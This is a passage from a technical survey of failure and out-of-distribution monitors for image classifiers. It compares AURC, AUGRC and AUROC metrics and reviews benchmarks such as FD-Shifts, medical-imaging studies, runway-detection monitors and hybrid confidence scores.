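
$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

The next table computes it for five predictions, two of them wrong, ranked by two different scores.

| Outputs accepted | Score A: latest output | Score A: error rate | Score B: latest output | Score B: error rate |
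|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0 | correct | 0 |
| 2 | correct | 0 | wrong | 1/2 |
| 3 | wrong | 1/3 | correct | 1/3 |
| 4 | wrong | 2/4 | correct | 1/4 |
| 5 | correct | 2/5 | wrong | 2/5 |
| AURC | | 0.25 | | 0.30 |

Score A has the lower AURC, but a system that has to accept four of the five outputs would do better with score B, which lets one error through instead of two. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out, AURC estimates the expected result when the acceptance rate is picked uniformly at random. It therefore gives as much weight to accepting 10% of outputs as to accepting 90%.

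AURC also rewards a more accurate network. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the network's error rate $e$. On a large test set, a perfect ranking has an AURC of $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$. A random ranking on a network with 5% errors and a perfect ranking on a network with 30% errors therefore both have an AURC of about 0.05.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, consider it an advantage that AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Some monitors change the network, for example by adding dropout or a different training loss, and so change which outputs are wrong. If a method makes the network worse but the extra errors are easy to detect, its AUROC can rise. ConfidNet, a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte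 Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax outputs of many runs with random neurons switched off. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower, and therefore better, than ConfidNet's on both data sets.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) avoids risk–coverage curves for the same reason. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its curve can be lower even if it is no better at finding its own errors. AURC is the better choice for comparing complete systems, and AUROC for judging the score alone. The problem does not arise when all the scores come from one unchanged network, because the error rate is the same for all of them.

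### AUGRC and other replacements

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to errors with high scores. An error at rank $t$ counts towards every later error rate and adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

to AURC. In a test of 10,000 predictions, the top-ranked output adds about 14 times as much if it is wrong as an output in the middle of the ranking does.

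Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), which divides the number of accepted errors by all $n$ outputs rather than by the $k$ accepted ones. An error ranked at the top then adds only twice as much as one in the middle. For the five predictions, score A gives 0, 0, 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, and score B gives 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so both average 0.20. Both scores also have an AUROC of 0.67, because each ranks the correct output above the wrong one in four of the six possible pairs.

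For a large test set and a network with accuracy $a$,

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Raising either accuracy or AUROC always lowers AUGRC, but it does not always lower AURC. When Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10, the one with higher accuracy and AUROC had the worse AURC because of a few highly confident mistakes among 446 errors. Many of the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabeled images.

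The choice of measure can change which method looks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six data sets, and the top three changed on five of them when AUGRC replaced AURC. AURC penalizes confident errors more heavily, which can be reasonable if a system will accept only its most confident outputs, because those errors would still pass its threshold.

An earlier replacement, excess AURC, subtracts the best AURC possible at the network's accuracy from the network's actual AURC. It was meant to measure the ranking alone, but Traub and colleagues cite several papers showing that it still depends on accuracy. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) keeps AURC but argues that such measures should also work with losses other than the plain error rate, for example when some classes are much rarer than others.

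AURC remains in use. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports it together with AUROC. *SpatialUQ* (2026) prefers it to AUGRC on the grounds that the two are equivalent when the error rate is fixed, as it is at 25% in its tests. They are not equivalent, because the two rankings of the five predictions have the same error rate and AUGRC but different AURCs. When the error rate is fixed, AUGRC is equivalent to AUROC.

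### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare how well methods from four research areas detect a classifier's errors. The areas are misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation.

The benchmark has six training sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, iWildCam (photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes) and CAMELYON17 (microscope images of tissue). Besides ordinary test images, it includes three kinds of shift:

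- **Unseen subclasses.** The class is known, but this variety of it was absent from training. A classifier for apes and bears might receive a kind of ape it has never seen. For CIFAR-100, the researchers trained on broad classes and held out one narrower class from each.
- **Corruptions.** CIFAR images have 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths.
- **New classes.** The images come from another data set or from classes held out of training. On SVHN and iWildCam, the researchers held out 40% of the classes.

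Unseen subclasses and corruptions are both forms of covariate shift, since the correct answer is still one of the network's classes.

Most of the methods use the softmax output or the logits, either from one forward pass or averaged over 50 passes with dropout. Three others, including ConfidNet, learn a confidence score during training. The only distance-based monitor is Mahalanobis distance, which the researchers tested on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. They also tested the other scores on convolutional networks. None of the methods is coverage-based.

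The next table compares the maximum softmax with Mahalanobis distance on the vision transformer. All AURC values from here on are multiplied by 1,000.

| Training data | Test | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary images | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| iWildCam | ordinary images | 86.1 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100 | corruptions | 69.0 | 83.4 |
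| CIFAR-100 | unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| BREEDS | unseen subclasses | 105 | 159 |
| SVHN | new classes: held-out digits | 147 | 124 |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes: CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes: SVHN | 456 | 470 |
| iWildCam | new classes: held-out species | 267 | 360 |

Across the whole benchmark, softmax had a lower AURC than Mahalanobis distance in all 12 tests on ordinary images and covariate shift. Mahalanobis distance was better in most of the new-class tests. The maximum logit showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, where it was worse than softmax on ordinary images (23.5 against 14.2) and better on new classes from CIFAR-10 (226 against 238).

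None of the methods beat the maximum softmax across the full range of tests. The three learned scores did particularly badly on data sets more complex than those their inventors had used. For a convolutional network on ordinary iWildCam images, their AURCs were between 95.8 and 143, compared with 62.3 for the maximum softmax.

Dropout helped a lot in some tests and hurt a lot in others. On the vision transformer, averaging the softmax over runs with dropout improved AURC from 267 to 163 on new iWildCam species, but worsened it from 62.5 to 304 on shifted CAMELYON17 images. The researchers also found that mutual information, which should detect a lack of knowledge, showed no advantage under distribution shift over the average entropy of the runs, which should detect ambiguity.

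### What the new-class tests leave out

For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed all misclassified in-distribution images. In ordinary OOD benchmarks, a monitor scores better for accepting these images, but counting them as errors would have shifted the focus away from new classes. The tests therefore measure how well a score separates new-class inputs from correctly classified in-distribution ones.

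The SVHN result, 147 against 124, therefore shows that Mahalanobis distance was better at separating held-out digits from correctly read ones. It would not necessarily catch more errors in operation, because some errors would be misread digits from known classes, and softmax was better at finding those on ordinary SVHN images (4.02 against 5.21). Which monitor catches more errors overall depends on how common new classes are.

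A larger share of new-class inputs also raises AURC, regardless of the monitor. If half of all inputs belong to new classes, even a perfect score has an AURC of 153, because the system must accept wrong outputs once it runs out of correct ones. A value of 185 is then only 32 above the best possible result. AURCs from tests with different mixes of inputs are therefore not comparable.

### Rounding errors in the softmax baseline

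Rounding may explain part of the apparent weakness of softmax in earlier work. In the standard 32-bit format, the largest value below 1 is about 0.99999994. With two classes, the maximum softmax therefore rounds to exactly 1 whether the logits differ by 18 or by 25, and the monitor can no longer rank the two outputs.

Confident, accurate networks are affected most. Jaeger and colleagues computed the maximum softmax for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at three levels of precision:

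| Precision | AURC | AUROC on errors |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| 32-bit | 3.48 | 0.859 |
| 16-bit | 7.61 | 0.693 |

The network and its answers are the same in every row. At 32-bit precision, rounding alone would have reversed the comparison and ranked softmax below Mahalanobis distance, whose AURC was 1.48. On BREEDS, rounding raised the AURC of softmax from 1.89 to 4.56, close to the 4.71 of Mahalanobis distance. The effect on convolutional networks was marginal. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax at 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a constant first.

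### How better novelty detection can mean worse error detection

Zhu and colleagues tested whether methods that improve OOD detection also help to find errors on in-distribution images. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The next table shows their ResNet-110 results on in-distribution images only. LogitNorm trains the network with logits normalised to a fixed length, and ReAct clips unusually high activations before computing the logits.

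| Method | AUROC on errors, CIFAR-10 | AUROC on errors, CIFAR-100 | AURC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.90 | 0.85 | 89 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.90 | 0.84 | 103 |
| LogitNorm | 0.89 | 0.80 | 118 |
| Maximum logit | 0.85 | 0.78 | 125 |
| Energy | 0.85 | 0.77 | 129 |
| ReAct | 0.80 | 0.75 | 128 |
| ODIN | 0.79 | 0.69 | 168 |

Outlier exposure barely hurt error detection on CIFAR-10, but every method detected errors less well than plain softmax on CIFAR-100. Two ImageNet networks showed similar drops. Scores computed after training, such as energy and ODIN, leave the network and its errors unchanged, so their entire drop comes from ranking errors less accurately against correct predictions.

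Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing the best possible rule for each target. Suppose accepting a wrong output costs 1 and rejecting any output costs $c$. For in-distribution inputs, a monitor should then accept an output if

$$\max_y P(y|x) \ge 1-c$$

For OOD detection, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are in-distribution. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the monitor should accept an input if

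$$\frac{p(x|\text{in})}{p(x|\text{out})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The one-feature cat-and-dog classifier shows how these rules can give different results. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and their values follow bell curves centred on 2 for cats and 8 for dogs, each with a variance of 8/3. Half of all inputs are OOD, with values spread evenly from −20 to 30, and rejecting an output adds a loss of 0.2.

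| | Image at 5 | Image at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likelier class | 0.50 | above 0.999 |
| Best rule for in-distribution errors (accept from 0.8) | reject | accept |
| Density ratio, in-distribution to OOD | 2.3 | 0.007 |
| Best rule for OOD inputs (accept above 1) | accept | reject |

A score that approximates the density ratio ranks in-distribution errors less than optimally. Its ranking agrees with the optimal one when OOD inputs fall between the known classes, which may be why the maximum softmax probability is a reasonable baseline for detecting both errors and OOD inputs.

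Methods that calibrate a network can also make error detection worse. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, reduced the AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.81. Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate the difference between calibration and error detection with two simulated models that give the same answers. The first model's confidence is its true probability of being correct, $q$, and the second's is $0.9 + 0.1q$. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 because they ranked their answers in the same order.

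### Errors and new classes in one test

Zhu and colleagues measured only in-distribution errors in this comparison, so a score that did badly could still be the better monitor where new classes are common. A 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, who give OOD inputs and errors separate thresholds, includes both in-distribution and new-class images. It counts accepting a misclassified in-distribution image or any new-class image as an error. The table gives the AURC of five scores, each used alone, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

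| Score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| ReAct | 214 | 336 | 291 | 132 |
| Mahalanobis | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |

Softmax was the best of the five scores on near-OOD images for both networks. On far-OOD images, energy, ReAct and nearest neighbours were better than softmax on CIFAR-100, but none of them beat it on ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance was much worse than softmax on the ResNet-18 and close to it on the transformer, so its value as an error monitor seems to depend heavily on the network. The researchers tuned each method on samples of OOD data, which makes the results for the OOD scores somewhat optimistic.

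Mahalanobis distance still added information on the transformer. With one threshold on the softmax and another on the distance, AURC fell from 98 to 77 for far-OOD images and from 241 to 226 for near-OOD images. But this calculation picks the best pair of thresholds for each acceptance rate using the test labels, so a second threshold can never make the result worse.

In a more realistic test on CIFAR-100, the researchers chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 images as OOD data, then tested with MNIST digits as the OOD data. The F1 score for accepting correct outputs was 24.4% with softmax alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. Using both would have reached 31.9% if the thresholds had been chosen on the test data.

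### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical data sets, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and microscope images of kidney cells. All the errors were on inputs of the kind the networks were built for. No method consistently beat the softmax score. Ensembles improved accuracy but not the detection of the remaining errors. The researchers got the same result when they repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs.

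The trust score did well on some data sets but badly on kidney cells and pneumonia X-rays, where plots of the features showed less separation between the classes. The score is a ratio of distances to two classes, which is less informative when the classes overlap.

Softmax was still far from sufficient. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every data set, but on most data sets a threshold that accepted 80% of correct outputs also accepted a large share of the errors.

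In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested 16 methods on both error detection and OOD detection. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with these artefacts as OOD data. The artefacts do not change the diagnosis, so this is covariate shift. The table gives the AUROC for two of the methods.

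| Images and network | Softmax, OOD | Mahalanobis, OOD | Softmax, errors | Mahalanobis, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Breast, ResNet-18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG-16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting the artefacts and worse at detecting errors in every row. It was barely better than chance at detecting errors on breast images. The researchers measured the distance at an early layer, where rulers and annotations are easiest to detect, but they report the same weakness on errors at every layer they tried. The data sets are small, with only about 55 ordinary breast images for testing, so small differences between methods mean little.

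Anthony and Kamnitsas also edited the artefacts out of the images and ran the networks again. Some diagnoses were correct only when the ruler or annotation was present. These diagnoses made up a larger share of the OOD images that the softmax monitor accepted than of all the OOD images. Under error labels, accepting them counts as a success, although the network would probably fail if the link between the artefact and the disease changed. The researchers recommend using both types of score, which made the remaining predictions more reliable but rejected more images.

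Softmax scores can also fail completely. *SpatialUQ* tested a DenseNet-121 on 25,596 chest X-rays and found that confidence detected failures with an AUROC of only 0.401, and entropy with 0.177. The entropy result is far below chance (0.5), although the paper describes both results as close to chance and attributes them to overconfidence caused by how the network was trained. Reversing the entropy score would give 0.823, about the same as the 0.813 of a five-network ensemble. High entropy on this task was a sign that the network was right, so a designer who used the score without first testing it on labelled images would have rejected the wrong outputs.

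### Setting a threshold with few labels

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared confidence scores with the distance from an input's features to the centre of the predicted class. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.923 for the maximum softmax and 0.822 for the distance. A logistic regression that combined softmax, entropy and distance reached 0.881, which was lower than the maximum softmax alone.

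Gogulapati then looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted outputs below 5%, with 95% confidence across all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size in the study. If a threshold accepts $m$ labelled images without a single error, the upper bound on its true error rate is

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{315}\right)^{1/m}$$

This falls below 5% only when $m$ is at least 171. With 250 labelled images, at least 171 outputs would therefore need to rank above the first error. If the accepted outputs included one error, even more would be needed. Neither the distance nor the three-part combination could meet the target with 250 images.

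With 1,000 labelled images, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test set with a 2.05% error rate, and the three-part combination accepted 80.6% with a 2.21% error rate. The study used one network, one training run and a simple distance that ignores how features vary together, so other distance scores might do better.

The 2026 results mostly support the older finding that softmax confidence is hard to beat at detecting errors on familiar images. *SpatialUQ* reports AUROCs of 0.913 to 0.923 for confidence on ImageNet networks and 0.641 to 0.717 for the score it proposes. Chest X-rays are the clear exception. ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and DeiT-B are designs from 2015 to 2020, so results on them may not carry over to newer and larger vision models.

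### Coverage, distance and confidence in one comparison

Guérin and colleagues are among the few researchers who have tested all three families of monitor on errors. They compared six monitors over the same 54 runs as in their simulation of a perfect OOD detector:

- one coverage-based monitor, Outside-the-Box
- one distance-based monitor, Mahalanobis distance
- four confidence scores: the maximum softmax and energy, each with and without ReAct

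They compared every pair of monitors with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one monitor is consistently better across the runs. They ran the test once with OOD labels and once with the network's errors.

The monitors compared differently when scored on errors than when scored on OOD inputs, possibly because rejecting a misclassified in-distribution image counts as a false alarm under OOD labels but as a correct detection under error labels. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall on errors, but not on OOD inputs. The benefit of adding ReAct to softmax or energy was also easier to see on errors. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that ReAct made error detection worse, but they used only ordinary test images, while Guérin and colleagues included new classes, covariate shift and adversarial attacks.

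The result for Outside-the-Box does not show that it is the best error monitor. A monitor can achieve high recall by rejecting more outputs, and a test of consistency does not measure the size of the differences. The 54 runs share three training sets and two network designs, so they are not independent. Outside-the-Box has no threshold to adjust, while the researchers gave each of the other five monitors the threshold with the best F1 score. Anyone deploying one of those five would have to choose its threshold without knowing which errors will occur.

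Most other benchmarks leave out coverage-based monitors, and one leaves out distance-based monitors as well:

| Benchmark | Coverage-based | Distance-based | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guérin and colleagues | Outside-the-Box | Mahalanobis | yes |
| Weiss and Tonella | neuron coverage | surprise adequacy | yes |
| Jaeger and colleagues | none | Mahalanobis | yes |
| Bernhardt and colleagues | none | trust score | yes |
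| Anthony and Kamnitsas | none | Mahalanobis | yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | none | none | yes |
| Li and colleagues | none | Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours | yes |
| Gogulapati | none | distance to class centre | yes |

Weiss and Tonella found that softmax scores outperformed both surprise and neuron coverage, but they ranked test inputs for people to label and did not set a threshold for rejecting outputs. Liu and colleagues compared neuron activation coverage with other detectors, but scored them on OOD labels rather than on errors. The original test of activation patterns had no softmax baseline. There is therefore very little evidence on whether a coverage-based monitor catches errors that a softmax threshold would miss at the same acceptance rate.

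## Combining monitors: the case of runway detection

A system can run several monitors and reject an output if any of them rejects it. This is worthwhile if the monitors catch different errors without discarding too many correct outputs. Dario and colleagues tested this on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They evaluated how well three monitors, one of them coverage-based, detected the network's errors.

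### Three monitors for one detector

The network is a small version of YOLOv5, an object detector that draws a rectangle around the runway. A rectangle counts as correct if the area it shares with the true one is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. This test is strict enough that a rectangle of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, because it scores 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. The output for an image is an error if the network misses the runway or draws any rectangle that fails the test.

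The three monitors run one after another:

1. **Flight conditions.** This monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For this task, the domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, with a descent angle between 2.2° and 3.8°, and also limits how far the aircraft may roll, pitch and turn. The monitor checks only the cone because the data set does not record the weather.
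2. **Image statistics.** This monitor computes an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four values is in the extreme tails of the training distribution.
3. **Boxes.** This monitor builds boxes around the logits of correct training detections and rejects an output whose logits fall outside them.

Under the definitions of Dario and colleagues, only the image-statistics monitor is an OOD monitor. The box monitor is an error monitor because it uses the network's own values. They also distinguish OOD inputs from inputs outside the operational design domain. An approach from five miles away is outside the domain. A snow-covered airfield in clear daylight is within the domain but is still OOD if no training image showed snow.

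This naming scheme is useful in practice because monitors that read only the input or other sensors can run before the network does. But it groups monitors by where they get their data, which may not match what they detect well. Mahalanobis distance would count as an error monitor, although in the previous section's medical tests it detected rulers and annotations much better than errors. Dario and colleagues partly address this by requiring researchers to evaluate every error monitor against whether the network's outputs are correct.

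### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The experiment uses three measures, each a share of all images:

- *safety gain* (SG): the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the output
- *residual hazard* (RH): the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output
- *availability cost* (AC): the network is right and the monitor rejects the output

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. Precision and recall on errors follow directly:

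$$\text{recall} = \frac{SG}{SG + RH}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{SG}{SG + AC}$$

A monitor that rejects everything has a residual hazard of zero, so this figure means little without the availability cost.

### Results on ordinary images

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The table gives percentages, and its last column can be calculated from the others.

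| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Flight conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Boxes | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Image statistics and boxes | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The image monitor caught errors on 4.1% of images and the box monitor on 4.0%, but together they caught 7.1%, so both must have caught the same errors on 4.1 + 4.0 − 7.1 = 1.0% of images. The same calculation works for the correct outputs that they discarded:

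| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors reject | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Only the image monitor rejects | 3.1% | 13.6% |
| Only the box monitor rejects | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Neither rejects | 13.1% | 59.6% |

Dario and colleagues conclude from the small overlap that the monitors complement each other. However, any two unrelated monitors with low recall would also overlap little. Each of these two catches about a fifth of the errors. If their decisions were independent, both would catch the error on about 0.8% of images, close to the 1.0% observed.

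On ordinary images, the image monitor is hardly better than chance at catching errors that the box monitor misses. It rejects 19.1% of all images. If a system used the box monitor and also rejected 19.1% of images at random, the random rejections would catch errors in another 3.1% of all images and discard correct outputs in another 14.0%. Using the image monitor instead of random rejection also catches another 3.1% and discards another 13.6%. The box monitor does carry some information about errors, since 38% of the outputs it rejects are wrong, compared with 20.2% of all outputs.

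With all three monitors, the system catches 48% of the errors and discards 39% of the correct outputs. Residual hazard falls from 20.2% to 10.5%, but rejecting the same number of images at random would reduce it to 12.0%. The remaining outputs are only slightly more reliable than before, with an error rate of 17.7%. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical systems.

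The flight-conditions monitor is weak as an error monitor, since the network was right on 78% of the images the monitor rejected. Its justification is instead that engineers designed and trained the network for approaches inside the cone, and a safety case may not cover anything else.

### Results on corrupted images

The researchers then added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the test images, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the flight-conditions monitor could not detect these changes. The table shows some of the results for the other two monitors, again as percentages of all images.

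| Images | Network wrong | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct outputs lost | Box monitor: errors caught | Box monitor: correct outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Mild noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Strong fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
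| Strong brightness | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |

Under the strongest noise, the image monitor catches every error because it rejects every image. Under mild noise, the network is still right on 68% of images, but the monitor rejects nearly every image and so discards nearly all of the correct outputs. The monitor has no information about how much noise the network can tolerate.

The image monitor can also miss a harmful change. Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the network's error rate, but the monitor rejects 19.4% of the blurred images, which is about its rate for ordinary images. The blur presumably leaves the four statistics within their usual ranges.

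The box monitor catches errors on only 4.7% of images under the strongest noise. Only 36% of the outputs it rejects are wrong, although the network is wrong on 82% of all images, so random rejection would be more precise. One possible reason is that the monitor checks the logits of the rectangles the network draws. If noise makes the network miss the runway, there may be no rectangle to check.

Dario and colleagues recommend using the image monitor first, to remove clearly altered images, and then the box monitor for finer decisions. They accept the high rejection rate on corrupted images because such images are rare. But the image monitor also discards correct outputs on 15.0% of ordinary images, which affects every flight. If the limits excluded the most extreme 1% of values at each end, four statistics would together reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training data. The 19.1%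 rejection rate therefore suggests that many of the new runways look different from the 22 in the training set, or that the limits were tighter.

The experiment used only one simple monitor of each kind, one small network, one task and synthetic images. A monitor that uses the image statistics jointly, or uses the content of the image, might do better. The experiment also did not test whether the boxes catch errors that a stricter threshold on the detector's own confidence score would miss.

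### Checking for features that should be present

The box monitor rejects an output when the network's values are unusual. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes a monitor that instead rejects an output when expected features are missing. The network in this case locates the four corners of a runway in a cropped image. The researchers build the monitor in four steps:

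1. The network divides the image into 256 patches and computes 384 features for each one.
2. An algorithm finds 512 directions in feature space such that a sum of no more than eight of them approximates each patch's features.
3. The researchers compare how often each direction is active in images from a flight simulator and three sources of satellite imagery. Directions with similar rates in all four, such as those for runway edges, count as "contentful". Those concentrated in one or two sources count as "stylistic", since they probably reflect colour or texture.
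4. They fit a formula that estimates from the active directions whether the image contains what the network needs:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0, \quad \beta_j \ge 0$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if direction $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If no direction is active, $\hat{p}$ is at most 0.5. Each active direction can only raise it, so the monitor accepts an output only when there is positive evidence for it.

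A version using only 34 of the 512 directions distinguished crops with a runway from crops without one, achieving an AUROC of 0.96. On average, 78% of the selected directions were contentful, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice.

The two meanings of "out of model scope" described earlier can conflict. Suppose the network detects the runway's edges but places a corner ten pixels from its true position. The input is out of scope for Guérin and colleagues because the output is wrong, but it may be in scope here because the features are present.

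The test did not cover errors of this kind, because all four corners lay outside the crop in every negative example and no correct answer was possible. On crops that did contain the runway, the network's median error was 1.9 pixels. The paper notes that errors above two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. Nearly half of the ordinary crops may therefore have errors of that size, and the AUROC of 0.96 does not show whether the monitor would catch any of them.

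### Hybrid scores

Designers can also merge two scores into one before setting a threshold. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the energy score with a feature-based score, the residual. This is the length of the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. With $-E$ for the negative energy, $r$ for the residual vector and a constant $c$, the hybrid score is

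$$-E - c\,\|r\|$$

In a 2025 paper on the limits of OOD detection, Li and colleagues tested ViM and a simpler hybrid, Hybrid-Add, which normalises the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax and adds them. For some networks, Hybrid-Add detected images from Textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the single scores either. When a new class has the same features as a known one, its logits are also the same, so both parts of the hybrid fail.

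Hybrids of coverage-based monitors have the same limit. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines a Gaussian range check on each neuron with clustered boxes that capture how neurons vary together. This can give the accepted region a better shape, but it cannot separate inputs that share the same features.

A hybrid can also perform worse than one of its parts. The residual provides little information about whether the network chose the right known class, so adding it can worsen a score that already ranks errors well. Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC, the combination of softmax and feature scores described earlier, to preserve that ranking.

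The next table compares these scores on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Each threshold accepts 95% of the correct in-distribution outputs, and the figures are the percentages of other inputs accepted, so lower is better.

| Score | In-distribution errors | Average of nine OOD sets | Textures | Similar new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.1 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 59.7 |
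| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 | 22.5 | 68.7 |
| ViM | 78.1 | 38.1 | 7.6 | 80.3 |
| SIRC, softmax and residual | 52.1 | 35.0 | 19.8 | 60.0 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0 | 30.1 | 15.7 | 58.9 |

ViM is excellent on Textures, but it accepts far more in-distribution errors than softmax, and more images from new classes that resemble the known ones. SIRC improves the average OOD result with little or no loss in error detection. It is also less affected by a misleading second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone was worse than chance. Combining it with energy in ViM raised the share of frames accepted from 14.2% to 44.6%, while combining it with entropy in SIRC raised the share only from 17.6% to 18.1%.

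### Which score is best depends on the costs

Xia and Bouganis assign a cost of $\beta$ to accepting an in-distribution error and $1-\beta$ to accepting an OOD input. They found that the maximum softmax was best when in-distribution errors dominated the total cost, and that other scores became better as OOD inputs grew more common or more costly. A designer can choose $\beta$ but usually doesn't know how many OOD inputs the system will receive.

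The table can be used to estimate how common OOD inputs must be before ViM or SIRC outperforms softmax. The network misclassified 19.0% of in-distribution images. If all wrong outputs are equally harmful, ViM causes less total harm than softmax only when OOD inputs make up more than about 49% of all inputs. For SIRC with entropy, the break-even point is about 3%. If accepting an OOD input is three times as harmful as accepting an in-distribution error, the break-even points fall to about 24% and 1%. These estimates apply to one threshold and to an even mixture of the nine OOD sets. If all OOD inputs came from similar new classes, ViM would be worse than softmax regardless of how common they were or how harmful each type of error was.

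Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for this problem, which researchers abbreviate as SCOD. Let $c_{in}$ be the cost of rejecting an in-distribution input, $c_{out}$ the cost of accepting an OOD input, and $1 - c_{in} - c_{out}$ the cost of accepting an in-distribution error. The system should reject $x$ if

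$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\Big(1-\max_y P(y|x)\Big) + c_{out}\,\frac{p(x|\text{out})}{p(x|\text{in})} > c_{in}$$

The left side is the expected cost of accepting the input and the right side is the cost of rejecting it, both divided by the in-distribution density at $x$. The costs also account for how common each kind of input is. If $c_{out}$ is 0, only the chance of a classification error matters. If $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ add up to 1, only the density ratio matters. These two cases are the separate rules for errors and OOD inputs from the previous section.

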